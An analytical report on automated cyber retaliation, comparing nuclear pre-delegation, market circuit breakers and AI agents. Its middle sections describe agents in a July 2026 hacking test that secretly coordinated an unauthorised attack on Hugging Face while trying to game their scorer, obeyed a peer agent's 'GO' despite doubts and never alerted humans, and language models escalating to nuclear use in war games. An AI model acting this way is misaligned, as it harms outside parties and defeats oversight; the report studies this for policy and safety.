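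The written-approval rule clearly and officially rules out automatic counteraction, but only for this programme. The national cyber strategy of March 2026 favours more aggressive action. Johnson's *New White House cyber strategy calls for aggressively confronting adversaries* quotes its aim to "detect, confront, and defeat cyber adversaries before they breach our networks and systems." RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, reads the strategy as widening the scope of retaliation for cyberattacks. Neither that aim nor wider retaliation requires a machine to decide. An operation that defeats an attacker before a breach allows more time for approval than a reply to an attack in progress.

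### Japan and other states

Japan's active cyber defence legislation, passed in May 2025, allows the police and the Self-Defense Forces to enter and disable servers used in serious cyberattacks. They normally need advance approval from an independent oversight commission, and they must consult the foreign minister before acting on a server abroad. The Self-Defense Forces also need an order from the prime minister. If there is no time to obtain the commission's approval, officials may act first and notify the commission afterwards.

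The emergency exception shortens the wait, but an official must still decide that the server is dangerous and the matter is urgent. Japan has therefore authorised fast human action abroad rather than automated retaliation. It is less clear whether an official could meet the law's requirements by approving a general rule weeks earlier and letting software apply it.

In 2015 the French defence ministry, which Feaver and Geers quote, placed cyber operations under the "highest level" of decision-making in Paris. That also suggests France would not allow automatic counterattack, although policy may have changed since. Much less is public about the rules in Russia and China, the rivals that matter most in American scenarios.

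### What happened with nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice in the 1950s. In 1957 President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances if there was no time for him or whoever was acting in his place to decide. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority between Eisenhower's presidency and Gerald Ford's.

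A fast surprise attack by the Soviet Union might have killed the president or cut his communications. Nuclear weapons also required specialist training that few people had. American leaders wanted the weapons always to be available, never to go off by accident or without authority, and to remain under tight civilian control. Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders made the weapons more available but weakened civilian control and the safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use. A commander who might have to act after losing contact with Washington needed everything required to give a valid launch order, and so could also have given an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below.

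The president attached limits, with written instructions that said when a commander could act. Authority was supposed to return to the president once communications resumed, though this would have been difficult in a fast-moving crisis. Feaver and Geers think the case for pre-delegation was strongest for defensive weapons, such as air-defence missiles with nuclear warheads. These had to be fired very quickly. They would also have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, so an unauthorised launch was less likely to start a war. Eisenhower took a personal interest in the danger to allies.

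But the authority expanded beyond defensive weapons. A plan called Furtherance provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In October 1968 President Johnson's advisers recommended changing the instructions to allow a response against only one of the two countries and to rule out a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Until then, instructions written in calm conditions could have led the United States to destroy both countries after an attack by only one. In 1976 the government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of the delegated authority.

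Feaver and Geers see speed, surprise and specialisation in cyber conflict too, but they point to two differences that make pre-delegation harder to justify. A ballistic missile's path reveals where it came from, whereas most investigations of cyberattacks end at a hacked and abandoned computer. The likely damage is also far smaller than in a nuclear war, and the president would probably be alive and able to give orders. A government would be taking the risks of delegation to prevent a smaller harm, and would be less sure whom it was attacking.

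Other differences between cyber and nuclear weapons could make delegation spread further. Authority over cyber operations would have to go to more junior people, because they see the attack and understand the software. Technology also changes so fast that conditions set on that authority a year ago may no longer fit. Feaver and Geers think delegated authority is even more likely to extend beyond defence with cyberweapons than it was with nuclear weapons, because cyberweapons are less destructive.

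They would let defenders block an attack without knowing who was behind it, but would require a positive identification before any significant retaliation. They would also allow limited action abroad if an attack threatened irreparable harm and the foreign country could not or would not help in time. Cyber Command might then stop the malicious process on the attacking computer without disturbing its other work. If that failed, it might shut the computer down, after weighing whether a hospital or power company depended on it. These are judgements for a commander. A program could make them only if someone had already given it data on what else runs on the foreign computer, which the defender often does not know.

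### When there is no time to ask

The case for automatic action starts from the short time available to respond. Goldman and Arquilla's *Cyber Analogies* (2014), a volume sponsored by US Cyber Command, compares the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile with cyberattacks that may require a response within seconds. It argues that governments may reluctantly have to decide before a conflict which military responses can be automatic. The editors recall that many people in 1946 found it unthinkable to give the military custody of nuclear weapons, but that by 1966 it seemed obvious. They thought opinion on authorising cyber responses in advance was still "in 1946".

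Feaver and Geers partly accept this argument. They expect some automation to be inevitable, because an attack may do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, and even an officer with full authority could be too slow. Attacks that need no operator would add to the pressure to automate. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) describes AI systems that can increasingly search for weaknesses, write the code to exploit them and attack in repeated cycles.

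Some also think that automatic action abroad would do little harm. Goldman and Arquilla report that Dorothy Denning and Bradley Strawser, writing in the same volume, argue that air defence can destroy things by mistake, whereas cyber defence is likely only to disrupt them, so governments might have more freedom to pre-delegate it. The editors reply that disruption can be extremely damaging in a closely connected world, and the Navy's experience with Welchia supports this.

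A lack of time is a strong argument for automatic isolation. Suppose malicious code enters one machine in a network and the number of infected machines doubles every minute. If an official takes ten minutes to approve a response, 1,024 machines will be infected by then. A program that isolates the infected machines after two minutes would stop the spread at four. But an automatic strike on the foreign server that sent the code would save no machines, because the copies already inside the network would keep spreading without the server.

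Disabling the source would stop an attack that relies on a stream of commands or traffic from outside, but blocking the connection usually works too. Even if a flood of traffic fills the victim's internet line, a provider can discard it further upstream. The choice is harder when the defender needs to keep the connection open. If an intruder were sending harmful commands through a power company's only remote link to its substations, cutting the link could leave the company unable to control the substations. Disabling the intruder's computer might then be the best remedy, and a person might be too slow to order it. This argument justifies automatic action abroad in a few emergencies, but not as a standard reply to intrusions.

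Feaver and Geers add that an aggressive counterattack may not need pre-delegation, because it is so technically difficult that people have to plan it anyway. This matches Borghard and Lonergan's point about access, and both arguments are weaker where a state has prepared its access in advance.

A shortage of skilled people could become another reason to automate. Otto reports that the demand Sutton described is driving a push to expand capabilities and integrate AI. But Sutton was talking about operations that somebody had requested, and AI could help staff prepare more of those without giving software the authority to retaliate.

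### Which premises are met

Premise 1, that a state's defence responds automatically, is met on at least some American government networks, which block attacks automatically. Many other states plausibly do the same, since the tools are widely available and hardly anyone objects to their use. Premise 2 is not met on the public evidence, because no government has acknowledged a defence that attacks foreign systems without a person's decision. The closest evidence is the NSA's ability to send responses back to an attacker and Snowden's account of an unfinished program. Premise 3 requires even more, because a second state would have to let its own programs respond.

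The absence of public evidence is only moderately reassuring. NSPM-13 and the annex to the August 2026 memorandum are classified, and so is most of what would show whether the NSA ever built MonsterMind. A government might hide an automatic counterattack because a rival who knew the trigger could avoid it or set it off on purpose. But a state that wanted to deter attacks would have reason to announce that its defences strike back, and none has done so. Feaver and Geers suggest publishing any existing cyber pre-delegation, partly to deter attacks. Secrecy is also risky, because a government that does not know whether its rival's defences retaliate automatically may automate its own in case they do.

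## Would AI agents react differently from fixed rules?

The programs in the four cases followed simple rules. Bordeebook's program applied the same multiplier whether the resulting price was $134 or $23 million. A state could instead hand its cyber defence to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses each step towards a goal.

An AI agent could plausibly be safer or more dangerous than a fixed rule. A language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, so it can probably recognise that a textbook should not cost $23 million and that ten strikes are an excessive response to one theft. But an agent could also find actions that nobody had listed, cooperate with other agents, and be harder to predict than a rule that an engineer can read.

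How an AI agent reacts depends largely on the goal its owner sets. In the run by Bichler and colleagues, the language-model agent that followed a simple program's price to the limit failed its customers but served its goal of profit. A defensive agent whose only goal was to stop enemy activity might likewise keep responding with increasing force without violating its instructions.

### The Hugging Face incident

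In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well AI agents could hack. Each agent had to retrieve hidden data from a piece of software by using a specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the tens of thousands of agents isolated, but some found a way to leave messages for one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though no person had told them to.

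Two staff members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and written reasoning. They found that many of the tasks were impossible, because the specified flaw could not produce the hidden data. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat the program that would score their answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find information about this scorer, and less to find stolen answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, 25 had received an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An AI system classified the agents, and the researchers had no time to check its work in detail.

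OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the attack, even as a way of cheating, did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the data they needed, but they wrongly assumed that OpenAI's scorer would also check how they had obtained it.

Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Some agents refused to take part, but this did not stop the attack. In another case, an agent asked whether it could email a dataset's owner to request access, and a second agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person.

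Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to act despite its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent treated this as permission and went ahead. Nobody could have changed bordeebook's multiplier by sending its program a message. If a state's defensive agents accepted instructions this readily, a rival might send them false ones, much as Sarao's false orders could mislead trading programs.

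### Cooperation that nobody planned

The agents' cooperation helped the attack grow. When one agent posted a discovery, others built on it and posted their own. This feedback loop ran between agents on the same side and needed no enemy response to continue. METR studied 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20 per cent were taking part when one agent confirmed a way into Hugging Face's systems, and more than 90 per cent eventually joined.

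The loop does not explain all the growth, because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. It was also cut short early on 12 July, when many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine.

The agents often coordinated poorly. They developed rules for pausing or vetoing actions, and in many cases followed them. But one agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an action that nobody wanted. Agents also blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A group like this can be dangerous without being well organised, and its mistakes are hard to foresee because its procedures are new.

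The incident unfolded slowly enough for people to stop it, but as with the book prices, nobody was watching closely enough. The message board the attackers used began on the evening of 8 July, more than two days before the attack. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but OpenAI's security alert came only on 19 July, after agents had also broken into more of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. No such monitoring was running on these tests.

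Hugging Face responded by cutting off the agents' access, so this was not an exchange between two opposed defences. An automatic counterattack would probably have hit the wrong target, since the agents launched much of the attack from a computing environment they had taken over, which another company's customer was renting. The incident is good evidence that agents can combine against a target without a plan from above, but it cannot show whether two defences would provoke each other.

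The agents were also running without many of OpenAI's usual protections. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the settings and instructions it uses for the public version of ChatGPT, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than a hundredfold. That is reassuring about ordinary use, although OpenAI was assessing its own product. But a military cyber unit might remove such protections, because a model that refused to hack would be useless for a counterattack.

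METR's account has limits too. The researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records, and they warn that those agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR said it had noted every removal that was important to its conclusions.

### Two-sided crises in simulation

Simulated crises are closer to the exchange between Country A and Country B. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues let language models make decisions for invented nations. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, some entered arms races, and a few runs ended in nuclear use. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a war game between the United States and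 China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) studied longer exchanges between newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one more against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The players moved at the same time, choosing from actions that ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

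Payne could observe the response to 268 of the players' moves at the nuclear level, which included alerts and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of these moves, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest move any player made was a return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of all choices.

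Agents that recognised an escalatory spiral did not always de-escalate. In a game between two copies of Claude Sonnet 4, one copy described "an extremely dangerous escalatory spiral" in its reasoning, but then chose an expanded nuclear campaign because it reasoned that backing down would invite pressure from every rival. In a game against Gemini 3 Flash, the same model identified a similar spiral and de-escalated.

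The combination of players also mattered. The table shows three games in the same scenario, which tested an alliance's credibility. On Payne's scale, 125 stands for nuclear signalling, 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons, 850 for a threat of strategic nuclear attack and 1,000 for full nuclear war.

| Players | Highest level reached | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash | 850 | 16 |
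| GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 575 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 125 | 40 |

In Richardson's equations, a moderate response from one side can keep an aggressive rival under control, because the rival's response coefficient never changes. The AI models in Payne's games adjusted to their opponents. When a game had no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually held back, and its opponents escalated because they expected it to keep holding back. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models. Restraint that works against a fixed rule can therefore fail against an agent that learns to expect it.

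GPT-5.2 escalated further in games with a deadline, where its median highest level was 900, than in games without one, where it was 175. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. If time pressure was the main cause, tests that give an agent plenty of time could make it look safer than it would be during an attack.

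Random accidents in the games also replaced some of the players' choices with more aggressive ones. The opponent saw the action but did not know it was accidental. At least one accident occurred in 86 per cent of the games. GPT-5.2 twice reached full nuclear war this way. It had chosen a final warning in one game and strikes limited to military targets in the other. Good judgement about how far to go helps little if the action turns out larger than the agent intended, as a cyberattack can when malicious code spreads beyond its target.

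### How far the simulations can be trusted

Payne calls his scenarios deliberately artificial, with invented states, simplified forces and rules for winning. Some players were told that an opportunity might never return, which encouraged them to press ahead. Their escalation may partly reflect a role they were playing. Each model played against itself only once, so the self-play results could easily change with repetition.

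The players had opposed goals, since each could gain territory only if the other lost it. In the pricing experiments by Fish and colleagues, both sellers benefited from high prices, and their agents settled on stable, high prices without communicating. Two cyber defence agents might also reach a stable outcome if both were instructed to avoid a wider conflict. Payne's results are therefore a warning mainly about agents that count a rival's loss as their own success.

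Jensen and colleagues tested many more situations but without an opponent. Experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model, and most of these answers were threats. The highest rate of actual nuclear use was 1.9 per cent, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which was also the model that most often chose not to escalate.

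All five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The researchers caused some of this variation by using a setting that makes a model's answers partly random and by shuffling the options each time. Still, an owner who tested such an agent once would learn little about what it would do the next time. By contrast, anyone who had seen bordeebook's price follow profnath's for two days could predict bordeebook's price on the third day.

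Each of these scenarios was a single multiple-choice question with no correct answer. The answers show that a model's choices vary, but not whether its advice is worse than an official's. Neither study tested a cyber defence, and a model might respond differently to a stolen file than to a nuclear threat.

### Many copies of one model

Scharre's warning that identical programs can fail together also applies to AI agents. About 95 per cent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI had not released. Hundreds of them made the same false assumption about the scorer, so they went after information they did not need. But the assumption came from a published paper on the test, and agents repeated it in their messages, so shared information may explain the error as well as the shared model does.

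Some evidence suggests that copies also arrive at the same ideas independently. On 9 July one agent created a personal mailbox on the crowded message board, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created its own, apparently without knowing about the first. Copies facing the same problem may find the same solution, or make the same mistake, even if they cannot communicate.

Variation between copies of an agent makes it less likely that they all fail at once, but more likely that at least one does. Suppose 100 copies guard 100 networks, and each has a 2 per cent chance of mistaking a harmless event for an attack and striking back. If their errors are independent, there is an 87 per cent chance that at least one strikes, though usually only a few do. If the copies always err together, there is a 2 per cent chance that all 100 strike and a 98 per cent chance that none does.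 The average number of strikes is two in both cases.

If copies of an AI agent make independent errors but can recruit one another, as the agents did in July 2026, a mistake by one could lead to strikes by many. Cutting the connections between them would reduce this risk, but it would also prevent a careful copy from warning the others.

Using models from several companies offers partial protection. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the models in 27 of the 28 pairs. Yet seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This is not necessarily an error, because, as the researchers point out, different advice for different countries may be strategically appropriate. But it shows that models from different companies can share a tendency, so agreement among them is weaker confirmation than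 it looks.

### What judgement could change in the four cases

The runaway book prices are the failure that judgement could most easily have corrected. An agent that read the Amazon page would have found the cheap used copies, and if its goal had been to sell the book, it would have had a reason to lower its price. A price ceiling would have fixed the problem more simply and predictably.

In the flash crash, an agent told to get a reasonable price could have slowed the mutual fund's sale when the market began to fall. It could not have stopped other firms from withdrawing, which was a sensible choice for each of them. An agent better at protecting its own firm might have left the market sooner, and agents based on the same model might all have left at once.

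Welchia's fault would be harder to remove, because no single copy sent enough traffic to cause trouble. An agent would have to measure congestion across the whole network and recognise its own small contribution. OpenAI's agents failed to prevent a similar problem on 4 July 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, when their sustained activity overloaded an internal service that many of them shared and caused an outage.

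In a contest like the one between Mirai and its rivals, agents could devise new tactics without waiting for a person to write them. In July 2026, agents found new methods and passed them on within hours, without a programmer. A botnet run by such agents could try a new tactic on the day it lost its devices, and a rival botnet could respond before either owner had looked at the results.

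## Who could stop an exchange between two states?

A financial exchange can halt every trader at once, because all of them trade through its system. The five-second halt in E-mini futures in 2010 worked that way. Two hostile states have no shared operator that could halt them both, and market halts have sometimes gone wrong even when the operator had full authority to impose them.

### How the American price limits work

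A month after the flash crash, American exchanges began to pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved sharply in the previous five minutes. The SEC's *New Measures to Address Market Volatility* explains that these pauses came only after a trade at an extreme price, so one mistaken trade could cause them. In April 2013 the exchanges began to replace them with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades at extreme prices.

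Each share has a price band around its average price over the last five minutes. The band normally extends 5 per cent in each direction for large companies and 10 per cent for most others. If a large company's shares have averaged $40, nobody can trade them below $38 or above $42. If people offer shares at $38 and no buyer takes them, trading in the share enters a "limit state". If buyers take up the offers within 15 seconds, trading carries on. Otherwise every exchange pauses trading in the share for at least five minutes.

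FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* pointed out that a market can leave a limit state by itself as soon as buyers appear, whereas a pause has to last its full length. More than 90 per cent of limit states end within five seconds, according to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019), which made the system permanent.

The band moves with the average, so it limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. A share that loses 4 per cent every five minutes stays within a 5 per cent band but is down 39 per cent after an hour.

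A separate rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading in shares stops for 15 minutes. It stops for another 15 minutes at 13 per cent, and for the rest of the day at 20 per cent.

Most of the evidence on the price bands is favourable. SEC economists found that they reduced brief, extreme price swings more than the earlier pauses had. Another analysis found that pauses and cancelled trades had become more common in smaller companies' shares, but the SEC thought this might be due to faulty reference prices, which the exchanges later corrected. The bands were still in force in May 2026, when the exchanges proposed fixed limits of 20 per cent for overnight trading. The exchanges acknowledge in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) that such limits could sometimes keep prices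 from adjusting to real news.

### 24 August 2015

On Monday 24 August 2015, heavy selling hit American markets as they opened, amid fears about the Chinese economy. SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, opened 5.2 per cent below Friday's close and was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. Five minutes later it had risen above its opening price. These figures come from an SEC staff study that Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* summarises.

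The price limits halted trading 1,278 times that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of the halts were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares. The affected products averaged more than three halts each, although 80 per cent of exchange-traded products had none.

The trouble began before the halts. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) covers 926 funds, 231 of which paused. Funds with the biggest jumps in trading volume were seven times more likely to pause than those with the smallest, and funds that had lost the most market depth were five times more likely than those that had lost the least. As in 2010, people were selling heavily while many of the usual buyers had withdrawn.

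But the halts made it harder for prices to recover. Nobody can see a current price during a halt, and if trading resumes at the wrong price, the next trades can quickly trigger another halt. Markets Media's *SEC moves to amend circuit breaker rules* concludes that the limits occasionally prevented a share from recovering after a sharp drop. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) says that the exchanges' inconsistent responses made the problem worse.

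The timetable for the bands caused further halts. At the time, the bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the trading day and narrowed at 9:45. More than a fifth of all limit states and pauses came in the five minutes after the narrowing, and the exchanges showed that some of these were unrelated to volatile prices. A group of investment and trading firms told the SEC that the narrowing had obstructed the recovery on 24 August.

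The market-wide halt, which might have given everyone time to think, was not triggered because it required a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index, and the index's official value fell only 5.2 per cent. The index used prices from the exchange where each company was listed, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38 per cent of its companies in the index. For the rest, the index still used Friday's closing prices, so the circuit breaker relied on old data while SPY was down by more than 7 per cent.

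The exchanges later changed the rules so that trading can resume only after an auction on the share's main exchange, which runs longer and allows a wider range of prices if necessary. In 2019 the SEC also approved ending the double-width bands in the morning. By then the new auctions had worked well in the volatile markets of February 2018, but there had not been another day like 24 August.

### China's circuit breaker

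China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 per cent in either direction, and for the rest of the day if the index moved 7 per cent, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute of the Bank of Finland.

The index fell 5 per cent on Monday 4 January 2016, the first trading day under the new rule. When trading resumed after the 15-minute halt, the index took seven minutes to extend its loss to 7 per cent, as volume rose to its highest level of the day, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). On Thursday the market closed after 14 minutes of trading, or 29 minutes including the halt. The World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China's stock markets?* (2016) cites a report that this was the shortest trading day recorded in China.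 The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

Traders who know the thresholds have a reason to sell before the market reaches them. Suppose a trader expects prices to be 5 per cent lower when the market reopens after a full-day closure, and otherwise expects no change. Selling immediately means accepting a price 1 per cent worse than usual, so the trader is better off selling if the chance of a closure is above 20 per cent. In what economists call the magnet effect, each sale pushes the index closer to the threshold and makes a closure more likely, which gives other traders a reason to sell too.

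The thresholds were also very close together. After the halt at 5 per cent, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market. In the United States, the market must fall a further 13 points after the first halt before it closes for the day.

Investors had reasons to sell besides the circuit breaker. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) notes that a ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire, and that some analysts expected more than 1 trillion yuan of shares to come onto the market. In Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), a spokesman for the regulator denied that the mechanism was the main cause of the slump but conceded that it had done more harm than good. The regulator had designed the rule, so it had an interest in playing down its role. Still, the magnet effect would predict the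 surge in selling immediately after the first halt.

### A circuit breaker set by treaty

A treaty could in theory provide for pauses in fighting, much as a stock exchange halts trading. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, the army officer Kyle Brown, the mathematician Julian Gould and the military ethicist Jesse Hamilton propose that all military AI systems contain a circuit breaker. It would respond to an "escalation metric" based on signs such as a growing number of combatants, new fronts and a wider variety of weapons. If the metric rose too quickly, every side's systems would pause or scale back their attacks, but their sensors would keep running so that commanders could see what was happening.

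Exchanges can halt trading because they have central control, which nobody has in a war. An aggressor could also make gains while staying below the threshold, like a share that falls 4 per cent every five minutes. The proposed remedies are a metric that captures subtler aggression and rules that let defenders respond in proportion, though defenders might still suffer short-term defeats.

Scharre is more doubtful. In war, he told 80,000 Hours, "there's no rough way to call timeout." He finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but does not know how anyone would apply one. He also thinks promises about military software would be hard to check, a point he makes when discussing how to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Outsiders can count missile silos, but they would have to inspect a state's software and operations to check such a promise. Few states would allow that, because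 it would expose their weaknesses.

Cyber conflict would make the metric harder to calculate. Each state sees attacks on its own networks but may hide the damage and its own operations. If the metric relied on reports from the two governments, it could be as out of date as the S&P 500 index was on 24 August. If it relied on visible traffic, a criminal with a botnet could push it over the threshold.

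The magnet effect could also appear, because a state that expected the treaty's circuit breaker to stop all attacks within minutes would have a reason to use its prepared access before then. A pause that tightened gradually, for example by halving the permitted number of attacks every minute, would give states less reason to strike just before the limit. But it would still work only if both states had installed the mechanism and left it switched on.

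### The side that stops first

According to the 2015 Defense One essay, people who noticed an automatic exchange early would still face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped. Either side could stop its counterattacks without a treaty, but doing so would leave it exposed, and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop together.

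The payoffs in this table are invented to illustrate the dilemma. Higher numbers are better, and B's result comes first.

| | A stops | A continues |
|---|---|---|
| B stops | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |
| B continues | 2, −10 | −6, −6 |

If A stops, B gets 2 by continuing and 0 by stopping. If A continues, B loses 6 by continuing and 10 by stopping. B therefore continues in either case, and so does A. Each loses 6, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped.

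But a defence that pauses its counterattacks can still block hostile traffic, isolate infected machines and close security holes. Suppose these measures reduce the loss from pausing when the rival does not to 2, and that attacking a well-defended rival gains nothing and uses up access worth 1.

| | A pauses, keeps blocking | A continues |
|---|---|---|
| B pauses, keeps blocking | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
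| B continues | −1, −2 | −6, −6 |

A and B each do better now by pausing, whatever the other does, so they don't need to trust each other or agree on anything.

Good blocking has to remove the attacker's gain as well as reduce the harm. If A and B could each still gain 2 by attacking while the other paused, each would want to continue if it expected the other to pause. Each would then try to convince the other that it would never stop.

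A state may also lose little by pausing alone for another reason. In a runaway interaction, A's program attacks because B's program attacked. If B pauses, A's program has nothing new to respond to, and the loop stops. So the dilemma is weaker in a purely automatic exchange than Defense One suggests. It would return if A's leaders chose to press the attack, or if A's program had tripped a redline that kept it attacking for the next hour whatever B did.

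B could test which situation it was in by pausing briefly. If a full day's exposure does 10 units of harm and the harm builds up evenly, one minute does less than 0.01 units. If the attacks stop, B has learned that A was only reacting. This test would be much riskier if A had a serious attack ready that could do all its damage within the minute.

### Limits a state can set alone

A state can also limit its own programs before a crisis without its rival's consent, but the rival may learn the limits and exploit them. The criminals behind Mirai would have accepted no such limits, so that contest mainly shows that an opponent may have none.

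**A ceiling on each response.** A price ceiling in either bookseller's program would have stopped the rise on Amazon. Suppose states A and B exchange cyber strikes, and each reply hits 20 per cent more machines than the strike before it, but B's replies can never hit more than 20 machines. A's replies then level off at 24 machines, but the fighting continues. If the two states take turns, with one strike a second, B would hit 600 machines a minute and A would hit 720.

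A ceiling would have made no difference to Welchia, because its individual messages were tiny. A ceiling also prevents a state from responding in full to a very large attack. An attacker who knows the ceiling can work out the worst retaliation it will face for each attack, and may decide that a large attack is worth it.

A **rate limit** restricts how much a program does in a given time. If the mutual fund's program had sold no more than 250 contracts a minute in 2010, its sale would have taken five hours, like the company's earlier one, and rising trading volume could not have sped it up. Other investors would still have been selling in a thin market. A limit would have helped even more with Welchia. If each copy had sent one ping a second instead of the assumed 300, 10,000 copies would have produced about 7 megabits of traffic a second rather than 2,208.

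A slow pace helps only if someone uses the extra time, and nobody did when the booksellers' prices changed once a day. A rate limit may also make a defence fall behind during a real mass attack. If it allows ten responses an hour, an attacker can use them up with ten simple decoys and then launch the main attack. The limit should therefore apply to counterattacks but not to blocking.

**A fixed list of permitted targets** would have kept Welchia off the Navy's network if its author had included only computers whose owners had agreed to the repair. The same restriction would have protected the people whose devices BrickerBot destroyed. It would not have prevented the runaway Amazon prices or the flash crash, because those programs were already acting only where their owners had chosen.

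Maintaining such a list takes constant intelligence work because attackers often change servers. An attacker who knows the list can use a machine that isn't on it, as Sandworm did with the Portuguese university's server. Worse, a third party could break into a listed machine and launch an attack from it, provoking a strike on the machine's owner.

A program's authority to act can be set to expire unless a person renews it. Welchia's deletion date came months too late, but a shorter limit would have changed two of the other cases. With a one-week limit, bordeebook's program would have raised its price from $134.97 to only about $713. With a ten-minute limit, the mutual fund's program would have stopped at 2:42, before much of the steepest fall, though with most of its contracts unsold.

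A defence could lapse when it is most needed because the official who should renew its authority is busy or cut off. An attacker could wait for the authority to run out, or disrupt the link that the official uses to renew it. As with a rate limit, the state can reduce this risk by letting only the authority to counterattack expire.

A state could require human approval before its programs act abroad. A bookseller asked to approve a price of $1,000 for an out-of-print textbook would probably have refused. Trading in the flash crash was too fast for people to approve each trade, and when people took over from paused programs, many withdrew from the market. A person had already decided to release the Welchia worm, so approval would have helped only if the worm had needed it again for every new network.

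The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article warns that without a way to halt all sides, human involvement "may only delay rather than prevent battlefield escalation". Its example is an AI system that reports Russian tanks crossing the Suwalki Gap, the short border between Poland and Lithuania, and proposes several responses. Commanders with only minutes to decide might accept whatever the system recommends.

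Requiring human approval for each reply could slow an exchange substantially. Suppose the first strike hits ten machines and each reply hits 20 per cent more than the strike before it. The 25th reply hits about 950 machines. At a tenth of a second per reply, the exchange reaches that point in two and a half seconds. If an official on each side takes five minutes to approve every reply, it takes just over two hours. Direct contact between the governments would be too slow for the first minutes of the faster exchange, so any limits would have to be in place before it began.

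Officials might also refuse. If an official approved nine in ten requests to strike, and each decision were independent, the chance of at least one refusal in the first ten requests would be 65 per cent. A single refusal is enough to end an exchange in which each strike only answers the previous one. Real decisions would not be independent, since an official who has approved nine strikes has probably come to see the exchange as a war.

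Requiring approval means some attacks will finish before anyone has decided. An attacker who knows about the rule can strike at night, or trigger so many alarms that officials approve requests without reading them. An official who receives 60 requests an hour has one minute for each.

A state could make all of these limits harder to exploit by announcing that they exist while keeping the numbers secret. Chinese investors could race to sell before the index fell 7 per cent because everyone knew the threshold. A rival that knew only that a ceiling existed would find it harder to plan around. But secrecy would make the announcement less reassuring, because the rival could not tell whether the ceiling was 20 machines or 20,000.
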